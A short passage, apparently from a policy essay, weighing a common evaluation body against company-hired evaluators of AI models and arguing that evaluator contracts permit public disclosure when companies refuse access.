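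A common body could apply the same test and reporting rule to every company, which is an advantage over evaluators whom each company hires for itself. But if it examined models only shortly before release, it would see less of the companies' daily practice. The incidents in the table involved agents running inside or on behalf of the companies, and at least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack hadn't been released.

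What the public learns from the evaluators will depend largely on their contracts. At a minimum, the contracts should let evaluators say publicly when the company refuses them access and what kind of material they had asked to see.
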